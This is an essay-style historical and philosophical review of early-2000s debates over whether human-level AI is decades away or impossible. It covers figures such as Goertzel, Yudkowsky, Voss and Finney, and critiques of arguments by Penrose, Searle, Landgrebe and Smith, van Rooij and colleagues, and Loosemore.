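# Claims that human-level AI is decades away or will never come: the debate of the early 2000s and how its arguments held up

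## What was being claimed in the early 2000s, and by whom

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people need intelligence to do. Its founders, in the 1950s, had in mind a machine that could match a person at all intellectual work. By 2000 only a handful of small groups still worked directly on building one, and some of them expected to finish within years. Critics answered that such a machine was decades or centuries away, or that nobody would ever build one, and that the groups would end up with programs of limited ability. Much of the debate took place on public mailing lists, between programmers, philosophers and enthusiasts for future technology, and many of their messages survive.

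Past failures supported the critics. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrongly predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Britain cut its funding for AI after a damning report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, and American military funding and private investment both shrank in the late 1980s. Japan's government spent a decade on its Fifth Generation computer project, but Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin (2007) remarked in *Artificial General Intelligence* that few people even mentioned it any more. They blamed its engineers for starting without a theory of mind. They wrote that work on general intelligence had by then "a bit of a bad reputation", as if it were the search for a perpetual motion machine. They thought the comparison unfair, since established physical laws rule out perpetual motion and no known science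 rules out a thinking machine.

### The builders and where they argued

Goertzel, a former lecturer in mathematics, psychology and computer science, ran the largest of these groups. His company, Webmind, was first funded in early 1998 and set out to create and sell the first truly intelligent computer program. At one point it employed 130 people, 60 of them in Brazil. It scheduled its engine, which was to show "true human-level intelligence", for completion in mid-2002. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) admits that the team repeatedly thought it was close to finishing. In 1999 it thought real intelligence was very close, but then had to rewrite the core of the system. At the end of 2000 it thought it was "almost there" again. The version it finished at the start of 2001 had hundreds of interacting settings to tune and ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to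 teach it. An investor then cancelled a round of funding worth millions of dollars, and the company closed on 2 April 2001.

Within a year Goertzel was recruiting for a successor, Novamente. In *New Novamente team members sought*, Goertzel (2002) described it as a future "seed AI" (a program able to improve its own design) that could set off a "hard takeoff" (a very fast rise past human ability).

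The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that began in July 2000 according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*, was devoted entirely to that idea. Its research fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky reasoned that smart minds build smarter minds, which build even smarter ones. He called the resulting break in history the Singularity. In January 2002, when a correspondent asked when it would happen, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: When Singularity?*, gave 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely. By the correspondent's reading of the archive, the range a year earlier had been 2008 to 2025.

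The third builder was Peter Voss, an entrepreneur in California. In December 2001, his *Adaptive Intelligence Inc* (Voss, 2001) advertised for staff and investors to help make what he believed would probably be the first general intelligence engine. He said programmers needed no background in AI because the project covered totally new territory.

All three advertised, argued and took criticism on a few mailing lists. The oldest was the Extropians list, which the Extropy Institute, a group devoted to overcoming human limits through technology, started in the 1990s. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts some 130,000 messages from about 2,000 people over roughly eight years. The list leaned heavily towards people who took radical technology for granted, but not all of them were outsiders. Members included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.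 Yudkowsky started a second list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), in February 2000 for people who wanted to discuss the most extreme possibilities without having to defend the subject each time. Its main topic was AGI, according to *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*. Goertzel ran a third list, on AGI alone. He later gave 2004 as its starting date, but messages survive from late 2002.

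The people building AI disagreed about how quickly its intelligence would grow. In *Re: \`friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky complained mildly that Goertzel pictured an AI whose intelligence would grow slowly inside an ordinary human economy, and he hoped to persuade him of a much faster scenario. The recruiting message for Novamente, which referred to a hard takeoff, suggests that he had some success.

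### Narrow AI, AGI and the choice of a name

Most AI work at the time was *narrow AI*, meaning programs that each do one kind of task, such as playing chess or diagnosing a disease. Webmind itself sold narrow AI products, including one that sorted internet messages about a company's shares into "bullish" and "bearish". Even if it did this well, it was of no use for anything else. If a customer wanted a different sort of judgement, a person had to define the new problem and adapt the program.

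*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can solve many kinds of problems, including new ones that its makers did not prepare it for. It differs from other AI more in how it acquires skills than in how many it has. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) defined general intelligence as the ability, in principle, to learn anything without a programmer adding each skill. He admitted that generality reduces performance on individual tasks. He argued that Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, would not have beaten the world champion if its designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and make medical diagnoses.

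Many researchers assumed that narrow programs would add up to a general one, piece by piece. Goertzel and Pennachin granted that this was partly true, but thought that the best way to build one ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole mind. If they were right, an observer could learn very little from a chess program's victory about how far away general AI was. Sceptics used the same point against the people trying to build it. According to LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of this community, the typical sceptical argument is that only narrow AI exists and that nothing shows progress towards the general kind.

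AGI also differs slightly from *human-level AI*, a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work a person can. Voss aimed first at roughly the abilities of an animal and left abstract thought and language for later. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked "human-level" as a measure because a machine mind might be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Yudkowsky's dates were for something beyond human level. Critics who said all these efforts would fail were therefore denying three different predictions.

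Around 2002 Goertzel and Pennachin were putting together a book of papers under the provisional title "Real AI", which implied that everybody else's AI was fake. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he asked friends for something less provocative, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the name but preferred it to "strong AI", partly because that term made existing programs "weak", which seemed needlessly insulting to the people who wrote them, and partly because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He also hoped that a milder name would lead funders and journal editors to take the work more seriously.

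The exact date is uncertain, and Legg was not the first to use the phrase. Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used it in a 1997 article on the dangers of future technology. Voss (2001), in *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops*, was already inviting people on 23 December 2001 to workshops on his "AGI model". The old and new names were both used for a while. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) still listed the coming book as "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence". The book was published in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*.

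### Four things that "AGI is far off" can mean

People who said AGI was far off or would never come made at least four different claims, sometimes within one message. Different evidence bears on each claim and, with one exception, a person can consistently hold one and reject the others.

An *impossibility claim* says that no computer program can ever reach human-level intelligence. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose defended a version of it in two books, arguing that human understanding depends on physical processes that no computation can reproduce. This claim does not settle when a thinking machine will arrive, because someone who agrees with Penrose could still expect engineers to build, quite soon, a device that uses the same physics and is not a computer.

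Fifty years of failure, or any longer period, could not prove that human-level AI was impossible, because the same failure would be expected if the task were merely very hard. Only an argument from principle could establish impossibility, though one working program would refute it. Voss acknowledged that the absence of any such system "seems to imply" that the goal is very hard or impossible. He answered that the solution to such a problem tends to look obvious once somebody has it, which is a reason to doubt that the goal is impossible but a much weaker reason to doubt that it is very hard.

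An *approach claim* says that a particular method or design will produce only limited systems. Anyone who believes that no program can reach human-level intelligence must believe this of every method, but someone can also believe it of one method and expect another to succeed. The most committed optimists often made approach claims about each other's work. Voss, for example, was sceptical of most of the field. He thought that concepts written in by hand would "cripple any aspiring AGI", and that evolving a mind by trial and error was extremely inefficient. But he held that existing hardware and software were good enough to build practical AGI with the right design, and he expected his own approach to succeed.

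Refuting the claim that a particular method won't produce human-level AI requires someone to make the method work. Confirming the claim is difficult because projects fail for many reasons. Webmind closed when an investor pulled out, before its engine was finished, and a week later Goertzel could still believe he had built three-quarters of a thinking machine. The engine's slowness and hundreds of settings count against its design, but the company's bankruptcy by itself hardly does.

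A *delay claim* says that human-level AI is at least several decades away. Eugen Leitl, a regular on the Extropians list, made one in June 2002 in *RE: Fluffy bunnies and the FAI* (Leitl, 2002), and he based it partly on an approach claim, since he did not believe that any team would write an AI explicitly. The only alternative he knew of was to breed one with evolutionary algorithms, programs that generate many variants, keep the best and repeat. That method had worked in nature, but it needed absurd amounts of computing power, and he did not expect suitable molecular hardware before 2040 at the earliest (a "meaningless date", he admitted). He concluded, "I don't expect human grade AI to emerge within decades". This conclusion depends on there being no third route. If there is one, the delay claim loses its support even if the approach claim is right.

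Leitl's view also shows that someone could believe human-level AI was far off without doubting that a path to it existed. He thought he could see a path, but that it was very long.

Others gave more tentative or longer timelines. Hal Finney (2000), in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, said only that superhuman AI "could easily take longer than 20 years". He argued that nanotechnology might not arrive in time, growth in computer speed might flatten out, software had always improved slowly, and AI researchers had often been over-optimistic. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, quoted on LessWrong, thought it might happen someday but doubted it would in "the next couple of centuries".

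A delay claim is false if human-level AI arrives before the stated period ends, and true if it doesn't. The builders' own dates, such as Webmind's mid-2002, can be checked in the same way. Hedged predictions are harder to test. Almost no outcome would refute Finney's "could easily", or Bostrom's position in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* that one should give "substantial probability" to machines outsmarting people within 50 years. Bostrom might not disagree with a critic who thought thirty years was too soon. Goertzel and Pennachin reported that serious estimates, among scientists who thought human-level AI was possible, ranged from five or ten years to centuries.

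### Finney and the missing path

The fourth kind, a *no-path claim*, is that no existing work gives evidence of a route to human-level AI. Finney, a software developer known for his work on the encryption program PGP, gave a clear example on 9 June 2002.

Yudkowsky wanted to build a self-improving AI that would be safe for humanity before somebody built a dangerous one, but Leitl trusted nobody to try. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, quoted the only instructions Leitl would give such a machine as it was about to take off: an emergency shutdown, or "liberal application of high explosive". Finney (2002), in *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, replied that both men were assuming AI would make significant progress fairly soon, when there was "little evidence that AI is on a successful path". He pointed to recent publicity about Cyc, a long effort to write down common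 sense for a computer by hand, which he considered a massive failure. Yudkowsky believed he had a blueprint that might succeed within a few years, but as far as Finney knew, no mainstream AI researcher had endorsed it.

The message stops well short of "never". AI presumably "cannot stay out of reach forever", Finney wrote, and he expected public attitudes to it to change in due course. Nor did he give a date. He suspected that nanotechnology, biotechnology and brain enhancement might cause severe trouble long before AI did, and he ended by asking Leitl which would come first. (He had misjudged Leitl, whose message about "decades" came four days later. One can want a technology under armed guard and still think it a long way off.)

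A no-path claim is about the evidence at the time it is made, so later success does not automatically refute it. If somebody had built human-level AI in 2010 by a method nobody had thought of in 2002, Finney would still have been right about 2002. A line of work would refute him if it was already under way that June and its results gave good reason to expect that it would lead to human-level AI, even if nobody on the list was paying attention to it.

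His evidence was too weak to support his conclusion. The failure of Cyc is a good reason to doubt that hand-written knowledge will produce a mind, but that is a claim about only one approach. To conclude that there was "no path", he also needed to consider the other approaches, and he did not do so in the message. The lack of endorsements for Yudkowsky's plan is even weaker evidence, because most AI researchers had stopped working on general intelligence and might have given a sound plan no more support than a bad one.

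## Arguments that no program can ever have general intelligence

Late in 2002 David Noziglia told the members of Goertzel's AGI list that they had misnamed their goal. He argued that they were really after "Artificial Consciousness", and that nobody could make consciousness out of finite computer programs. He saw human intelligence as a set of separate tools for jobs such as perception and calculation, and he considered the members' work on such tools valuable. "Building the tools is possible," he wrote. "Coordinating them is possible." But he suspected the members of hoping that the tools, once joined up, would start to analyse themselves, become creative and pass the Turing test, in which a machine must convince people in written conversation that it is human, and he thought this was impossible.

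Goertzel replied that Novamente had a single overall design, which his team was coding and testing step by step, and was not a set of tools joined together. Some of its parts had commercial uses of their own, which happened to help with funding. He expected consciousness to "come along for free" with AGI. He was a panpsychist, someone who believes that everything, down to particles, is conscious to a small degree. He also thought people could build a conscious machine without fully understanding consciousness. He had once shared Noziglia's belief that no algorithm could produce a mind, but he had since read nearly everything on the question and no longer found any of the arguments convincing.

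Neither man gave the other much reason to change his mind. A coherent design may still not work, and Goertzel admitted that he did not expect his philosophical remarks to convince anyone. His best point is the one about understanding, since people brewed beer for thousands of years before they knew what yeast was. Noziglia's case had a larger flaw. In the passages that Goertzel answered, Noziglia assumed without argument that the next step required consciousness and that programs could not have it. Penrose, whom Goertzel named as holding the same belief, did give an argument for it.

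### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

Mathematicians prove statements about numbers by applying fixed rules to axioms. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel found a limit to what any one set of axioms can prove. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) applies a later form of his theorem to an AI that proves statements from a set of axioms. If a machine could list the axioms, and they are strong enough for basic arithmetic and consistent (no contradiction follows from them), then there are statements that the AI can neither prove nor disprove from those axioms.

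Gödel showed how to construct such a statement for any system F of this kind. The statement, G, is a sentence of arithmetic that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F did prove G, it would contradict itself, because it could also verify that the proof exists. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, which means that G is true.

The philosopher John Lucas used this result in 1961 to argue that the mind is not a machine, and Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline, the argument runs as follows.

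1. Suppose that some program, F, can prove exactly what human mathematicians can establish about arithmetic.
2. Human mathematicians are consistent and know that they are, so they know that F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, if F is consistent, then G is true and F cannot prove it.
4. Mathematicians can follow that reasoning, so they can establish that G is true.
5. They can therefore establish something that F cannot prove, which contradicts step 1.
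6. So there is no such program, and human mathematical understanding is not a computation.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2, the claim that mathematicians are consistent and know it. A program can carry out the reasoning in step 3 as well as a person can. F itself can prove that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, but it can't prove that F is consistent. So the person's only advantage over the program is knowing that F is consistent.

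Mathematicians may not know that their own reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a handful of logical axioms, and in 1902, when his second volume was at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from them. Penrose replies that mathematicians find and correct such errors, and that his argument covers only what they would accept as beyond doubt after proper reflection. But then the argument is about an idealised mathematician, and nobody has shown that real ones come close enough for the theorem to apply. Real mathematicians guess, make mistakes and fix them, and a program could work the same way. Gödel's theorem puts no limit on a program that sometimes contradicts itself. Alan Turing made much the same point in a 1947 lecture.

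Even if mathematicians are consistent, Penrose's argument requires them to know it, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If mathematicians were such a system, they could feel sure that they were consistent and still have no proof. Anyone who insists that they do know is assuming that they are not a program, which is what Penrose set out to show. Mathematicians would also have to recognise F as a description of themselves, and F might be far too long for anyone to survey. In his second book, Penrose tried to get round this by having the mathematician merely suppose that she is F. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that assuming one knows one's own reasoning to be sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not one is a computer.

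Even if the argument succeeded, it would be of little use to a forecaster, because the only task it puts out of a program's reach is proving a sentence constructed to defeat that very program. Turing's halting problem is similar. No program can always predict correctly whether any other program will eventually stop, because somebody could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite. More computing power does not help. But *What AI Cannot Solve* points out that such limits concern guarantees that cover every possible case, and that programs can still solve plenty of individual cases. People can write software even though they have no infallible method for the halting problem either.

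### Consciousness and performance

The best-known philosophical argument against thinking machines has even less bearing on what machines will be able to do. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes out answers, and the answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle knows no Chinese and learns none in the room. He is doing everything that a computer does when it runs a program, so, he concluded, running a program is not enough for understanding. (He did not think that no machine could understand anything. He regarded the brain as a machine.)

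Philosophers have argued about the room ever since, mostly over whether the man, the rulebook and the room might together understand Chinese even though the man does not. Searle assumes from the start that the answers are perfect, so if he is right, a program could do all the work of a translator or a physicist without understanding any of it. That would matter a great deal to anyone wondering whether the program had experiences or deserved moral consideration, but it would not change the expected date of human-level AI, as long as "human-level" refers to intellectual work.

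Penrose recognized this difference and, unlike Searle, held that a computer could not even imitate everything a conscious person does. His example was mathematical proof. His argument has serious faults, but at least its conclusion is about performance, so a program could in principle refute it.

Noziglia drew a conclusion about what engineers could build from a claim about consciousness. That conclusion follows only with the further premise that some intellectual task requires consciousness. Someone could support this premise by naming such a task and explaining why no unconscious process could do it. Without the premise, he and Goertzel could have disagreed about consciousness and still made the same forecast.

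### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complexity

The most detailed recent defence of the impossibility claim is *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (first edition 2022), by Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Their argument doesn't rely on Gödel's theorems or on claims about consciousness. They define AGI by performance, as AI whose intelligence at least equals that of human beings, or which can cope with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do. They deny that engineers will ever reach even the general ability of a crow. The University at Buffalo (2022) announced the book in *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world*, and replied "not by 2025, not ever!" to Elon Musk's 2020 prediction that AI would overtake people within five years.

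Slightly simplified, their argument has these steps.

1. An AGI would need an intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
2. The only way to engineer one is to write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system, roughly the brain and nervous system.
3. To emulate a system's behaviour in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts that behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
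5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. So nobody can emulate it in software, and AGI is impossible.

A *complex system*, here, is one with many interacting parts whose overall behaviour nobody can derive mathematically from the rules that the parts follow. The weather is a standard example. Landgrebe and Smith list seven features of such systems. Their parts and boundaries change over time, for instance, a steady supply of energy keeps them from settling down, and tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones. (Richard Loosemore, who also argued from complexity in the AGI debates of the 2000s, concluded only that the usual way of designing a mind would fail.)

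William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's own university, attacked the fourth step, that nobody can model a complex system. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, wrote that this could mean either that mathematicians currently know of no method for modelling complex systems or that no such method could exist. Only the second would make AGI impossible, and in his view Landgrebe and Smith provide evidence only for the first. They say they mean mathematical impossibility and give the halting problem as an example. But Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that a solution exists, whereas they go through existing methods and argue that each is inadequate. They add that a new method would need a bigger revolution than the invention of calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought it would never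 come. Rapaport replied that physicists before Newton might have ruled out calculus on the same grounds.

He also noticed that Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining complex systems as the ones that nobody can model well enough for reliable technology. Under that definition, the fourth step is automatically true, and the argument depends entirely on the fifth. To establish that the brain is complex in this sense, they would have to show independently that no adequate model of it is possible, not just that it is chaotic and intricate.

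The second step, that engineers must emulate the human system, is also doubtful. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a process, which means reproducing in detail how it works, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. Many AI researchers want only the results. The results don't have to be perfect either, since people drive badly and miss puns, and a machine needs only to fall somewhere within the human range. These objections don't depend on enthusiasm for recent AI, since Rapaport thought that programs like ChatGPT do not really understand language and expected that general intelligence would need other methods as well.

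The philosopher Jonathan Simon raised a related objection in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (Simon, 2023). He argued that the complexity of the brain might prevent engineers from copying a particular person but not from building another system with human-level intelligence. Similarly, meteorologists can't predict exactly when and where a particular hurricane will come ashore, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes in general do. Simon also disputed the claim that people cope with complex surroundings in a way that no approximate model allows, because people cope with hurricanes largely by using approximate computer models.

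Landgrebe and Smith answered Rapaport that their argument does not depend on perfection. They wrote that people cannot model any complex system, including whatever allows a foraging parrot to master a new situation, and have no idea how to emulate one at any level of exactness. But "no idea how" describes the present state of knowledge, which Rapaport had accused them of relying on. They also traced the limit to the probably biological basis of human mathematical skill. Their argument requires mathematicians to be permanently unable to model themselves, whereas Penrose had credited mathematicians with a power that no program could have.

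Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the core argument in a second edition. ChatGPT had arrived in the meantime, and Landgrebe and Smith now applied the argument to large language models too. Their latest version is an essay of October 2026, *Why machines will still not rule the world*, in which Landgrebe and Smith (2026) give most of the weight to one feature of complex systems, *non-ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate the opposite with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round:

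$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05$$

But a player who wins once and loses once goes from 100 to 150 and then to 90, a loss of about 5% a round. Nearly everybody who keeps playing ends up with almost nothing, and a few very lucky players pull up the average. Someone who knew only the average would badly mispredict what happens to any one player.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that machine learning has the same weakness. A learning program adjusts itself until it makes few errors on its training data, and theory guarantees good results on new cases only if they come from the same statistical distribution. Human life keeps changing, so new cases never quite meet that condition. This is a real problem for engineers, but it doesn't prove that general intelligence is impossible for a program, because a method without a guarantee may still work. People also learn from a past that differs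 from the future, and they have no guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond well to new situations without preparation, and that this is what intelligence is, but they don't show that no program could do the same.

In the same essay, they answer a common objection, that the brain is a physical system and that a computer could in principle simulate any physical system. They call the second claim a conjecture, and they point out that a simulation would need the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. Both points are fair. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment. But it wouldn't have to, because a simulation that did what the original brain does would already meet their definition of AGI.

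Landgrebe and Smith do not claim that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once somebody knows the relevant equations and starting conditions, only that nobody can obtain these. They call their thesis "the in-practice unobtainability of relevant models", which is close to what Rapaport said they had shown. This large concession also undermines the comparison with perpetual motion, which they revived after Goertzel and Pennachin had rejected it. A perpetual motion machine would break the laws of physics, but Landgrebe and Smith agree that existing brains obey them.

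Landgrebe and Smith distrust high test scores, partly because of an audit by OpenAI, which in February 2026 stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The auditors examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions, presumably from their training data. However, some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which would have made the scores too low. Landgrebe and Smith grant that bad tests do not prove AGI impossible, but they predict that better ones will show programs failing at anything absent from their training material. That prediction is hard to reconcile with programs that now prove theorems nobody had proved before.

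### Whether learning from human data is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and four colleagues (2024), who work in cognitive science, computer science and philosophy, accepted that human thought may well be a form of computation, so a program with human-like intelligence exists in principle. But they argued that nobody could find it by learning from data in any realistic amount of time. They presented this as a formal proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, and concluded that any AI built in the next few decades or so is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

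They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with perfect data. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them, and she can use any learning method, present or future. Her task is to find a program $A$, no longer than some fixed length, that satisfies

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $s$ is a situation described in $n$ bits and drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}_n$, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of those a person might show in that situation. The fraction is the chance of choosing a human-like behaviour at random. The program only has to beat that chance by a small margin, $\epsilon(n)$, which may shrink as situations get more complicated, but not too quickly. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, but her chance of success must not be negligible.

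By *intractable*, van Rooij and colleagues mean that no method can do this in a time that grows only as a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. Their proof rests on the standard assumption that a large family of hard problems has no fast solution. When $n$ is 10, a method that takes $n^3$ steps needs 1,000 and one that takes $2^n$ steps needs 1,024. When $n$ is 100, the first needs a million steps and the second about 10³⁰. A method that easily solves small cases of an intractable problem may therefore be useless on large ones.

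The proof connects Dr. Ingenia's task to a problem that Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable in 2022. The problem gives a set of labelled examples and a guarantee that either a short, efficient program predicts every label perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The problem is to decide which is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and if it kept failing, almost certainly none would. This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible, so Dr. Ingenia cannot have a fast method.

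Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found the flaw. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that learns from examples of human behaviour, but the proof requires her method to work on Hirahara's examples, which could follow almost any pattern. Guerzhoy pointed out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that a method might succeed on human behaviour and fail on Hirahara's examples, in which case there is no contradiction. Van Rooij and colleagues actually proved that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could generate, and computer scientists had known something similar since the 1980s.

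He showed that nothing in the proof's mathematics depends on the data being about people. The same steps would also prove that learning to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection, is intractable, although programs learned to do it years ago. They would even prove that no program can feasibly learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players keep to the rules of chess, and people rarely produce random strings of letters. A learning method with the right built-in biases can exploit such regularities, as some neural networks do with natural images. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that its structure is too hard to learn. One might argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results look like noise to an observer. Guerzhoy doubted that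 they can do this in their heads, and if they use pen and paper, the written steps could go into the training data and make learning easier. He did not claim to have shown that human-like AI is feasible, and he agreed with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable.

Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard in their theorem. But a program that plausibly continues people's sentences already chooses human-like behaviour far more often than chance, at least for situations the size of a sentence. The researchers would answer that the likeness breaks down under rigorous testing and as situations grow more complicated. That may be true, but their theorem does not prove it for human behaviour in particular.

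Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest had published a similar result about neural networks in 1992. They proved that training is intractable, in the same sense, even for a tiny network with two hidden units and one output. According to *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026), the result concerns the worst case and does not make every practical case hard. The theorem still stands, and engineers now routinely train networks with billions of adjustable connections.

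## Arguments that minds are too complex to design

Richard Loosemore, the other critic who argued from complexity, had trained as a physicist and worked on theories of human thought. Between 2005 and 2008 he told members of the SL4 and AGI lists that almost all of them were designing minds in a way that was unlikely to succeed. This was an approach claim, though a very broad one. He was optimistic about AGI itself. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) defended the idea that a machine much cleverer than people would design still cleverer ones.

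### Order that nobody can derive

Loosemore (2005), in *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, began with what happens when someone connects a large number of simple units that exchange messages and adapt. Usually the result is chaos. Sometimes the whole thing locks into one state and stays there. In a few cases, though, the system as a whole shows regular patterns that nobody seems able to derive from the units' rules, and Loosemore kept the term "complex system" for these. (When Yudkowsky called the subject "chaos theory", Loosemore replied that chaos theory had no relevance to AI.)

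His example was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised around 1970. It takes place on an unlimited grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At every tick, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise it dies. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are live. A person chooses the starting pattern and makes no further moves.

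Many patterns soon settle into scattered debris that sits still or blinks. But one arrangement of five cells, the glider, reappears every four ticks one square further along the diagonal, so it seems to move across the grid. A larger pattern, the glider gun, keeps producing new gliders. The rules contain nothing about movement. Loosemore asked whether anyone could find equations that would derive descriptions of all such forms from the rules. He thought nobody ever would, because he believed there were none.

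He was right that there is no general shortcut. Mathematicians have shown that patterns in Life can carry out any computation, so a method that always predicted whether a pattern would die out would also solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible. *More Really is Different* (2008), by the physicist Mile Gu and colleagues, used a similar strategy to study an idealised grid of atoms that each point one of two ways. It proved that some of the grid's large-scale properties cannot be computed from the forces between the atoms. Loosemore welcomed the result but said he didn't need anything so strong, since he claimed only that such properties can be impossible to work with in practice. The proof depends on the grid being infinite, and the cosmologist John Barrow thought its implications for finite systems were unclear.

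A method may work for the case an engineer cares about even if no method works for every case. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering fields from physics to computer science, notes that scientists can sometimes derive a theory of large-scale behaviour from a more detailed one, although it calls the design and control of such behaviour an "elusive goal". The Game of Life gives some support to both sides. Its enthusiasts discovered gliders by watching patterns run, which is how Loosemore thought people would have to learn about complex systems. But they could then use known patterns as parts. In 2000 Paul Rendell designed and built a working Turing machine, a simple general model of a computer, inside the game, using parts he could not have derived from the rules.

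### From patterns to minds

Loosemore then argued that minds are probably complex systems. A mind has to form new concepts from experience and connect them to things in the world. He thought any mechanism able to do this would contain many adaptive parts acting on one another, which usually makes a system complex. In his view, designers who thought their own systems weren't complex had generally avoided saying how those systems would learn and develop. He didn't claim to have proved that minds are complex, and he thought a proof was impossible in principle because it would need the link between parts and whole that complexity rules out.

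If Loosemore was right, the orderly features of thought that people notice in themselves, such as definite concepts and reasoning from evidence, belong to the mind as a whole. AI designers built those features into the parts. Loosemore considered this unwarranted, because in other complex systems the parts behave quite differently from the whole. For example, a glider in Conway's Game of Life moves across the grid, although the individual cells stay in place.

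He also predicted that such a program would run comfortably for a while on a few well-organised pieces of knowledge supplied by a programmer, before it "gradually seizes up" as it has to grow and learn for itself. He compared this to tiling a gently curved surface with a flat pattern, where the first few tiles seem to fit. An impressive early demonstration would therefore be very weak evidence that a design was sound.

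In 2008 he illustrated the danger with an imaginary mind. In it, evolution has produced units that build concepts but spend most of their energy fighting one another. They also fall asleep, have offspring and become obsessed with what small groups of other units are doing. An observer could still make sense of much of this. One unit would seem to stand for *chair* and another for *upside-down*, and the birth of a new unit would often look like two ideas combining. The observer might decide to build a cleaner version, in which each unit had a precise meaning and formed new units by a precise procedure, and think this only removed some waste. But the mind works because of the fighting, much as an ecology depends on competition between species, and its intelligence would collapse without some of those mechanisms.

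The disorder need not be large. The mind could be 99% understandable, with 1% that appeared to serve no purpose. Someone who built a version without that 1% could not work out what was missing, because knowing what the missing mechanisms do would not reveal what they look like. Perhaps no addition could even make that version work.

Loosemore thought that this left a builder with three options:

- Build the clean version and hope that it works. He thought most AI researchers were doing this, and that if minds were like his imaginary one, it would never succeed.
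- Build the clean version and then search for the missing mechanisms. He put Goertzel in this group. The search could conceivably succeed, but the builder would have to go through possible mechanisms almost at random, perhaps with a computer the size of a planet and as much time as evolution took.
- Stay as close as possible to the human cognitive system, since evolution has already done most of the searching, and adjust the details by experiment.

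He favoured the last of these. He wanted researchers to build and test many systems and study how changes in the parts affected the whole, instead of spending years on one design, as was usual.

Loosemore described all this as an argument about risks, not certainties. In a postscript reprinted in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006), he accepted that a reasoning system of the kind he was attacking might turn out not to be complex, which would be "extraordinarily interesting". But he also concluded that the risk was high enough for everyone to assume the worst. That conclusion needs an estimate of the risk, which he never gave. A team that thinks there is one chance in ten that he is right, and has no better design, has good reason to carry on.

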